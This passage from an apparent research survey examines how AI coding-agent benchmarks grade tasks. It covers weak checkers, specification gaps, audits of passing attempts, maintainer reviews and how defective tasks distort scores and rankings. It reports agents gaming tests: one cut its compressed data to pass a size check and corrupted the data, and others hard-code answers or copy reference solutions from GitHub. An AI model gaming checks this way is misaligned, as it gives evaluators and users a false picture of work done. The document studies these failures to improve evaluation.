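An execution audit could easily miss a change of units in the checker because the change causes no errors. The four views also differ on when to trust a checker. Advocates of the execution audit mainly want the checker to accept the result of a real run. Those who mine developers' changes trust tests that programmers wrote for their own project. People who compare a task's parts, and experts who review them, also ask whether an agent could pass without doing the work, or do the work and still fail.

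### What each kind of check can miss

Suppose step 2 of the rainfall chain has to produce `towns.json`, with a field called `towns` that lists each town and its rainfall. One agent's script ends like this:

```python
try:
    towns = merge_names("rainfall.csv")
except Exception:
    towns = []

with open("towns.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({"towns": towns}, f)
```

If camelot has named the columns 0 and 1, `merge_names` crashes while looking for a column called "town". The script catches the error, writes `{"towns": []}` to the file and ends normally. The file exists, the exit code is 0 and the `towns` field is present, so three checks pass although the file contains no towns. A file that gave every town a rainfall of zero would pass them too.

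| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A file exists | Something created a file with that name | An empty file, or one left over from an earlier run |
| The exit code is 0 | The program ended without reporting an error | Errors the program caught, or a program that did nothing |
| A field is present | The file has part of the right structure | Empty or wrong values |
| The content matches a reference | The result agrees with the makers' result | Any mistake the makers made too |
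| The behaviour passes tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| A model judges the result | The model found it acceptable | Whatever the model overlooks or doesn't know |

Comparing the content with a reference would catch both bad files, but it might reject a correct file that lists the towns in a different order. If the makers' own run had merged Norton and Morton, the comparison would accept only files with the same mistake. Behaviour tests could run the agent's script on a second table with a blank row or an unusual name. These tests are better suited to tasks that ask for a program than to tasks that ask for a single file.

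Makers who tighten a weak check may therefore pass less incorrect work but fail more correct work. Checking that a file exists will rarely fail correct work, whereas an exact comparison often can.

A result can have the right structure but the wrong content in real benchmarks too. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional design work, reports that some results got full marks for structure even though a model judge found that they violated a requirement. It doesn't count these as proven errors, because the judge may have been wrong or the request unclear.

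### How SW-A²-Bench grades its tasks

Nearly all the sample checks in the SW-A²-Bench prompt for chains are of the weak kinds, so a chain could pass every item on its verification list with an empty result. Human reviewers were a second safeguard, but under Chen and colleagues' criteria the outputs only had to allow a "reasonable assessment" of whether the task met its objectives.

Chen and colleagues use a language model as a judge to score the tested agents. It compares an agent's terminal output and files with the verified answer, so it should detect an empty list of towns. But they don't report how often the judge is right. The only judge prompt they print is for a different job, deciding whether an agent card covers a skill on the experts' list.

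Judging is harder for benchmark tasks whose correct output varies between runs. For example, Stable Diffusion can draw two different pictures from the same request, and both may be correct. The judge has to decide which features of the recorded picture matter. Several reference runs would help, since a feature that varies between correct runs shouldn't affect the score. The writing agent runs each single-repository task at least twice, but its prompt includes no instruction to compare the results.

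A model without the expected answer has a more basic limitation, because the specification may not determine the result that the tests expect. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) asked models to find the faults in 110 cases of code that had failed hidden tests, by reading alone. Twenty readings by three families of models left 57 cases unflagged, and in 44 of these (77%) the specification didn't determine the expected result. Forty readings by six families left 32 unflagged, and the specification still didn't determine the expected result in 25 of them (78%).

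More readings clearly helped, but the models never flagged 25 of the 68 cases in which the specification left the answer open, compared with 7 of the other 42. Some of those 25 may not be mistakes by the models, because a judge is arguably right to approve an answer that the instruction allows, even if the hidden test rejects it.

### Requirements that only the tests contain

Hidden tests are fair if the task's instruction states the requirements they check. *Relic* (2026) says that "test instances may be hidden, task requirements should not be". For example, if an instruction asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the makers may test it on an unseen JSON file, but not on a YAML file, because the instruction never mentions that format.

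Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how often tests from existing projects break this rule. He uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for information missing from the specification, such as a constant's name, a module's path or the exact text of a message. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct.

Ding's audit analyses tests in five programming languages without running them. For each test that counts towards the score, it finds every name, path and literal value (one written directly into the code, such as an error message) that the test depends on, and classifies each by whether an agent could know it. On held-out examples, about one flag in nine was wrong (89.2% precision), and the audit missed about one dependency in fourteen (92.9% recall). ABA and similar auditors were less precise, but they judged whole tasks, which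 is harder than tracing a name.

Ding applied the audit to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of 98 development stages, or milestones, from seven repositories. On average, a milestone changes 27.4 files and has a specification of 1,348 words. Despite these long specifications, 25 of the 98 milestones had a test that depended on a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer. That count covers only names and paths, so it could be higher if it included milestones whose tests require an unstated message.

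Ding looked at 35 published runs. Build units, the parts of a project that compile together, failed in 80.6% of runs if they had such a dependency, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one. If the affected units would otherwise have failed at the lower rate, the gaps account for about two-fifths of their failures. However, the affected units may have been harder in ways the comparison didn't capture.

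A second experiment avoids that problem. Ding took the reference solution and withheld one hidden name from it. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. The solution was otherwise the developers' own, so these failures had nothing to do with skill. A compiler that can't find one name may reject the whole unit, including tests of unrelated features. In a language such as Python, a missing name might affect only the tests in one file.

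Four other benchmarks suggest that the gaps depend on how the makers wrote the specifications. At least a third of the tasks had gaps when the specifications were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. This supports comparing each task's parts before release, whoever does it. On SWE-Milestone, removing the affected tests changed scores within repositories but left the ranking of agents largely the same.

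A search for names can't settle every case, because some unstated requirements are reasonable. Aggarwal and Hu therefore have a model judge list everything the tests require of a repair, including functions, values, their order and messages. The judge marks each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. If the judge can describe a reasonable, correct repair that would fail, the tests are too specific, even if most developers would have made the choice the tests require.

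Tests that check a fix's internal implementation get the worst grade. Suppose a bug report describes a problem that users see when they call `Report.render()`, but the test calls `Formatter.format_cell()` directly. A programmer could fix the bug correctly in `render()` and still fail the test.

The usual remedy is to add the missing names to the instruction, but this can give away part of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies how hints taken from reference solutions change the information agents receive. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on configuring software for deployment, early specifications repeated 58 of the 61 constants that the hidden checks tested for. A program that only copied values from the specification solved the pilot tasks.

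The team discarded the pilot results and rewrote the text to describe only what a customer could observe. It also kept the copying program as a permanent test of new tasks. Other task makers could easily do the same, since a task that such a program can solve clearly reveals too much.

### What chains of dependent tasks add

Ding's definition also covers inconsistencies when one task builds on another. Suppose the tests for a first milestone require a function called `merge_towns`, but the specification doesn't name it. An agent writes an equally good `combine_towns` and fails. The next specification says to make `merge_towns` ignore capital letters, which is confusing because the agent's code has no such function. The makers' reference solution never has this problem because it continues from their own earlier code. SWE-Milestone has 109 dependencies between its 98 milestones, so this could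 happen in many places.

Requests in a chain can also contradict each other. If an early request requires town names in capitals and a later one requires lower case, no program can satisfy both sets of tests. Makers have to remove or change the old tests when a request reverses earlier behaviour.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the reference solution for each stage must pass the tests for all earlier requirements as well as the repository's original tests. This would expose such a contradiction before release. As in *CLI-Universe*, different authors write the tests and the reference solution. People review the tasks, then check agents' trial runs for faults in the tasks that the reference solution didn't expose.

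*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another benchmark of linked requests, requires three models to each agree that a specification contains enough information to pass the hidden tests. All 4,404 specifications met this condition, including 575 that no agent had solved without seeing the tests but that reviewers considered hard and fair.

The unanimous votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the authors and the reviewing models had seen the hidden tests and could easily read a missing detail into the text. The BOBA team acknowledges this and has planned a human review of 80 requests, with reviewers who won't see the developers' patches or the agents' results. Eighteen of the 80 appear to contradict the tests for an earlier request.

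When a chain of steps passes files along, the makers can check only the final output or the intermediate files too. If the rainfall checker looks only at the final web page, an agent may call a column in `merged.csv` either "town" or "place". Checking `merged.csv` as well lets the makers see which step failed, but they must then either specify the column names or write a checker that accepts any sensible ones.

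### Attempts that pass without doing the job

OpenAI's categories of faulty task included tests that check too little, but its reviewers judged the tasks rather than the attempts that had passed. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 attempts counted as successes on five benchmarks.

In a DeepSWE task about saving snapshots of a program's memory, the test checked only that one compressed snapshot was smaller than another. In one attempt, the agent passed this check by cutting its compressed data until it was one byte smaller than the other file, which left the data corrupt.

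The TestJack system audits each attempt with an agent that has three copies of the repository: one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one with neither. The agent splits the instruction into requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It then looks for code that the tests never run, hard-coded answers, special treatment of the tested inputs and ordinary mistakes. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which must fail on the attempt and pass on the reference solution.

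A second agent then uses the instruction to decide whether the new test checks something the task requires. It may not infer requirements from the reference solution. TestJack rejects the attempt only if a valid test fails.

Both conditions are necessary. A test written from the instruction alone might expect the wrong answer, and running it on the reference solution exposes many such errors. A test written from the reference solution alone might enforce details that nobody requested. Yao and colleagues express the underlying assumption as

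B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G),

where B(T₀) is the behaviour the official tests check, B(P) is what the instruction requires, and B(G) is everything the reference solution does. TestJack searches the part of B(P) that lies outside B(T₀). A specification gap breaks the first inclusion, because the tests then check something outside B(P). The method is therefore designed to find tests that are too lax and does nothing for correct attempts that strict tests have failed.

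| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected by TestJack | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

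The overall rate of 34.4% is heavily influenced by DeepSWE, which accounted for four-fifths of the rejected attempts. The combined rate on the other four benchmarks was 18.6%. The DeepSWE result is awkward for people who favour handwritten tasks and checkers, though the length of the tasks may explain part of it. If an agent had an independent 98% chance of meeting each of a task's 30 requirements, it would miss at least one 45% of the time.

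TestJack's standard is also very strict. One violated requirement is enough for a rejection, and some requirements are only implied by the instruction, so a model has to decide whether they count. The reference solution can't fail, because the system discards any test that the solution doesn't pass. Running the audit on solutions by developers who had no part in writing the task would show how strict it is. If it rejected a third of those too, its results would be much weaker evidence about agents.

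The full audit cost about $9 per passing attempt on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, going by the published totals. A cheaper version audits a few randomly chosen attempts at each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4% of the cost, but only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to vague instructions. A doubtful test affects one attempt in the full audit but can fail every attempt at the task in the cheaper version.

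Before looking at any attempts, the system wrote extra tests from the instruction, the official tests and the reference solution. These tests caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit rejected. SWE-ABS, an earlier system that also strengthens tests in advance, caught 9.9%. Benchmark makers who want to find lax tests should therefore have several agents attempt each task before release, then audit the attempts that pass.

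Tests that are too strict may be easier to find by reading. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair project, Dan and colleagues flagged 161 tasks by comparing the files. They then ran four combinations of model and software on every task and had a model examine the failures, which flagged 39 more. The two projects count different things, but the contrast makes sense because a reader can find a name in the test file that the task doesn't state, whereas a missing test isn't there to be read.

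### What project maintainers reject

In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches written by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

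The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had once accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

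The gap of 24 points overstates how often the tests were wrong. Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because of its quality, such as poor style. Only the first two reasons count against the tests, since a badly written patch can still do everything the bug report asked. TestJack's 7.6% for the same benchmark may be so much lower because it comes from a newer model and covers only violated requirements.

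METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected valid work in only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding of material faults in at least 16% of the full set, because with so few tasks the 95% interval extends to about 19%.

The maintainers in the study also lacked the automatic checks they would normally run, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may well do better. The 68% baseline is still a useful warning for the other methods, since even experts reviewing their own projects reject a good deal of work that earlier reviewers accepted.

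### Testing the tests that agents write

When an agent writes the task, it often writes the tests too, and those tests may check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined test code that agents had submitted to software projects. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 67% of new test files contained strong checks of the program's results. The others might import a testing framework and call functions without properly checking what they returned.

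ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, has a rule for excluding such tests. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent gets documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It must write new code that behaves the same way. Another agent, with access to the original source code, writes the tests.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* requires each test to contain a proper assertion, pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program. Since the task is to reproduce the original, a test that the original fails must be wrong. A test that the dummy passes can't distinguish real work from none. For example, a dummy that always ended normally would pass a test that checked only for an exit code of 0.

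Specification gaps are less of a problem here than in most benchmarks because agents can run the original program. An agent that needs the exact wording of an error message, for example, can trigger the error and read it. But it still has to think of the right input, and the documentation covers only part of the program's behaviour. The four leading agents that Meta's researchers analysed spent 23% to 34% of their actions trying out the original program.

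But rejecting a dummy is a low standard for a checker, because a program can be far better than a dummy and still be wrong. Mutation testing is more demanding: researchers plant small faults in a correct program and count how many the tests detect. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) reports such an experiment on 165 applications, with an average of 74 faulty versions per application. Each fault violated one requirement of the specification.

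Agents wrote complete test suites from the specifications, and 88% of the tests passed on the correct program. But even the best agents' tests caught fewer than 60% of the faults. The tests often left out relevant combinations of inputs. When agents wrote the applications instead, their code passed 82% of the reference tests, so they seem to be better at writing software than at checking it.

*SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) found an even larger gap using recorded defects in 78 Python repositories. Seven agents wrote tests that mostly passed on the repaired code (91.47%) and ran most of the code affected by the repairs (80.48%), but only 26.36% met the fail-to-pass condition. Makers who check only that agent-written tests pass on the reference solution and run most of the code could therefore keep many tests that miss the defect.

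Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 tasks in the same format, for which the company changed how agents write and check the tests. Agents write tests for each program in up to 15 independent runs, using five models, so that one model's misreadings or missed cases are less likely to determine the whole set of tests. Vetto keeps Meta's requirement that tests pass on the original and fail on a dummy, and also removes tests with unstable results. It then removes tests that repeat one another, because the score is the share of tests passed, and ten tests of one feature would give that feature ten times the weight.

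After that, "judge" agents inspect the environment and the tests, and "doctor" agents repair the problems the judges find. The same judge then checks each repaired task again, and a person takes over if several rounds fail. Other agents try to get a high score by cheating. People make the final decision on every task. This description comes from the product's maker. A count of the planted faults that the old and new tests detect would be better evidence that the changes worked.

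The makers of the rainfall chain could do the same on a small scale by giving the checker the reference file and several bad ones: an empty list, a table of zeros, a table with Norton and Morton merged, and a table in the wrong units. They should also include a correct file with the towns in a different order. A good checker would accept the reference file and the reordered one, and reject the rest.

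## How much defective tasks change scores and rankings

Third, the four views differ on how much defective tasks matter. If these tasks lower every agent's score by the same number of points, a team that only wants to know which agent is better can ignore them. Audits are worth doing if they change which agent looks best, or if somebody needs to know how good the best agent is.

### A formula for the score

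Suppose a share b of a benchmark's tasks is defective. An agent passes a share s of the sound tasks and a share f of the defective ones. Then

observed score = (1 − b)s + bf.

The observed score is therefore lower than s by b(s − f). f falls when tests are too strict and rises when they are too lax. If f equals s, the defects don't change the score, however many there are.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are defective, and the best model scored 80.3%. Even if that model solved every sound task, those tasks would contribute only 70 points. The other 10.3 must come from defective tasks, so the model passed at least 0.103 / 0.30 ≈ 34% of them. This minimum is 28% using the agent-assisted review's count of 200 broken tasks and 42% using the engineers' count of 249. If the model solved 95% of the sound tasks, the 30% estimate implies that it passed 46% of the defective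 ones.

Agents can pass defective tasks for several reasons, so a benchmark with 30% defective tasks doesn't limit scores to 70%. The simplest reason is a weak test, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 tasks. By their count, the best model must have passed at least 105 defective tasks, so at least 36 of those had a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading instruction.

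A copied or remembered solution will satisfy even requirements that the instruction leaves out. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Agents can also guess a hidden detail, and their guesses may often be right. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests seemed to require an arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message, but which nearly every leading agent passed. The agents tended to make the same choice as the developers. The researchers suggest asking models for such details with and without access to the repository, to tell whether the models infer them or remember them.

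They also give measured values for the formula. Their two judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified as overspecified. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 88% of the other tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones, which implies an overall score of about 75%. That is 13 points below s, but defects may not account for the whole difference, because the flagged tasks may also be harder.

### Deleting tasks and repairing them

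Wang and colleagues recalculated public scores after deleting the tasks ABA had flagged. The average score rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. When they deleted only tasks with major issues, the leading systems gained about five points on SWE-bench Verified.

Deleting any group of tasks that agents tend to fail raises the average score, whether those tasks are defective or just hard. ABA also flags many tasks that agents pass, so it isn't simply flagging failures, but it could still flag hard tasks more often than easy ones.

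Regrading the same patches with repaired tests measures the effect more cleanly. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen test requirements that the flagged tasks didn't state, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. The loosened tests still had to reject the original code and accept the developers' fix. Of the failed patches, 61% now passed. This would raise each submission's total by 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine percentage points.

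Loosening a test also lets some bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed now passed, but this added only two to six tasks per submission. They treat the nine-point gain as an upper limit because they inspected only a few of the newly accepted patches.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 63 tasks with repaired tests and unchanged descriptions. The success rate of Opus 5.5 rose by 38.1 percentage points on the same patches, and that of the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B rose from 15.2% to 31.0%. The stronger model gained more, as expected from the formula, because an agent that can solve more tasks has more correct patches that defective tests can reject. Defects therefore lower agents' scores by different amounts, even when every agent's correct patches are equally likely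 to be rejected.

Buchanan and colleagues report success rates, averaged across agents, before and after Terminal-Bench tasks were revised. For 24 of the revised tasks, the changes add up to a gain of about three percentage points on the full 89-task benchmark, and three tasks account for nearly three-quarters of that gain. Two of the three ask for a program that works in two languages. Their tests required the source folder to contain only the source file, but the instructions didn't mention this. After the team fixed the problem, success rates rose from 5% to 80% on one task and from 5% to 67% on the other.

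On another task, the rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair, because a faulty container had left the checker with nothing to compare against, so it had accepted wrong output. A successful repair can therefore lower a score. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified cut the scores of the top five agents by an average of 14.56 points. Aggarwal and Hu's correction raises scores on the same benchmark, so the errors that the two corrections address partly cancel, and an uncorrected score may be roughly right by accident.

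Repairs can also show that tasks no system had solved weren't especially hard. Dan and colleagues examined 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with repaired instructions. Every system they tried had failed 18 of these tasks before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18. On the revised benchmark, the best system solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and each task is solved by at least one system. The 99.4% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the model is newer and the team discarded 89 tasks.

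### When the order of agents changes

Suppose agent A beats agent B by some margin on sound tasks. The gap in their observed scores is

(1 − b)(s_A − s_B) + b(f_A − f_B).

If agent A leads agent B on the sound tasks and both pass the same share of defective tasks, A's overall lead shrinks but A stays ahead. When 30% of the tasks are defective (b = 0.30), B can overtake A only if B's lead on the defective tasks is more than 2.3 times A's lead on the sound ones. This could easily happen if A leads by one point on the sound tasks, but if A leads by ten, B would need a lead of more than 23 points on the defective tasks.

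Ding found that specification gaps moved scores within repositories but hardly changed the ranking, presumably because no agent could know the hidden names. Such gaps are hard to notice from scores alone. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), experts reviewed 58 verdicts on an agent-built benchmark and judged five wrong. In all five, an agent had been marked as failing because of details missing from the task. The system's automatic quality checks can't catch these faults when they lower every model's score alike.

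Other faults affect one agent far more than another. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks that used the database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, and the benchmark recorded those ungraded attempts as failures. Grading them under the benchmark's own rule closed the gap.

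Rankings also changed when Wang and colleagues recalculated them without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, some systems rose or fell by eight places, although the top three stayed the same. On Terminal-Bench 2, systems in the top 15 moved by up to seven places.

These changes in rank look less dramatic because the scores are so close. On the filtered SWE-bench Verified, the systems in fourth to fifteenth place are all within 0.8 percentage points of one another, a difference of at most four tasks. Rank also depends on the choice of filter. Deleting all flagged tasks moves a system called Warp from eleventh place to fourth, while deleting only those with major issues moves it to fifteenth.

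*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) tests whether such changes carry any information by applying the SWE-ABS corrections to the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores, eight swapped places. When the researchers instead removed the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs again swapped. The order of close neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also finds too little evidence to separate adjacent ranks. These results make it less impressive that all 30 agents changed rank in SWE-ABS and that 28 of 30 did in Aggarwal and Hu's study.

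But the correction did shrink the leading group. Before it, Dong and colleagues couldn't statistically separate the top 23 agents from the leader. Afterwards, the group had only five members. That helps someone choosing an agent, even though the exact ranks within the group still mean little.

### The longest chains in SW-A²-Bench

Nobody has published a corrected score for SW-A²-Bench, so the formula can only narrow down the explanations for its low results. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the coordinating agent received the correct list of steps for each chain and had to assign every step to one of the generated software agents. A chain counts as completed only if all the assignments were right and the agents then did the work. The published percentages imply these counts for the 27 longest chains:

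| Coding system | Chains of 2–3 steps completed | Chains of 4–5 steps completed | 27 longest: all steps assigned correctly | 27 longest: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 48.0% | 39.3% | 12 | 2 (7.4%) |
| Codex CLI | 54.1% | 32.8% | 7 | 2 (7.4%) |
| OpenHands | 63.3% | 34.4% | 8 | 3 (11.1%) |
| EnvX | 61.2% | 23.0% | 12 | 3 (11.1%) |

With so few tasks, the 95% interval for three successes in 27 attempts runs from about 4% to 28%, which is too wide to rank the systems by the last column. Wrong assignments ruined 15 to 20 of the 27 attempts, whether or not the tasks were sound.

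If no agent can pass a defective chain, f is zero and s = 0.111 / (1 − b) for the two better systems. Even if half the chains were impossible, these systems would have completed only 22% of the sound ones. They would have completed half of the sound ones only if about 21 of the 27 chains were impossible. That many defects seems unlikely after an execution audit and a human review, so weak agents are probably the main cause of the low scores. However, the results fit a smaller share of defective chains, perhaps a quarter, just as well as they fit no defective chains.

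Tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. The systems succeeded 34% to 37% of the time on single-repository tasks, compared with 39% to 46% overall on chains. Their rate fell to 10% to 14% on the single-repository tasks rated hardest, which are also the most likely to be affected by broken environments.

Results for each task would help show whether failures come from weak agents or from defects left in the tasks. The four systems completed ten long chains in total, counting repeats, so they could have solved between three and ten different ones. As many as 24 chains could be impossible if the systems solved only three different ones, but at most 17 if they solved ten and the judge was right to pass them.

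Rerunning the audit's commands in a fresh container would identify the chains that still work, and step-by-step logs would help diagnose the rest. If all four systems stop at the same missing file, the task is probably at fault, whereas failures at many different points suggest weak agents.

A current model could then try the unsolved chains with the original repositories and the list of steps, without the generated software agents. The models in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, are now well behind the best, so a current model would probably solve some of these chains, which would show that those tasks can be solved. For any chains still unsolved, the makers could use the method from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which took specifications that two models had failed and had models search them for details that the hidden tests required but the text omitted.

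### Decisions based on scores

Rankings matter little when a decision depends on a model's absolute capability. OpenAI says benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and distort research priorities.

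Suppose a company required extra safeguards for any model that could solve 85% of tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro. A model that solved 95% of the sound tasks and 46% of the defective ones would score 80.3% overall, so the company wouldn't apply the safeguards. More than four-fifths of the model's failures would be on defective tasks, so researchers who studied those failures to find its weaknesses would mostly be studying flaws in the benchmark. Weak tests cause the opposite mistake by overstating a model's ability, so a company may give it work that it can't do reliably.

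Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Under his proposed rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", publishers would report with each score how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise results on private benchmarks, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", because outsiders can't check those benchmarks.

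Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing audited scores beside the raw ones. Warp's two positions show why the audited score should come with a list of the deleted tasks and the reasons. *One to More, More to One* (2026) does this for a version of SWE-Bench Pro with 618 of the 731 tasks. It removes only tasks with published evidence of defects: 83 for mechanically detected problems with the specification, 26 that two families of models found underspecified, three whose reference patch failed when regraded, and one from OpenAI's audit. The last figure is presumably so low because OpenAI kept its labels for individual tasks private.

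Publishing the details that hidden tests require may let later models learn them in training and pass without working them out. Benchmark makers could avoid this by adding those details to the instruction or loosening the test before release, so that no hidden requirements are left to publish.
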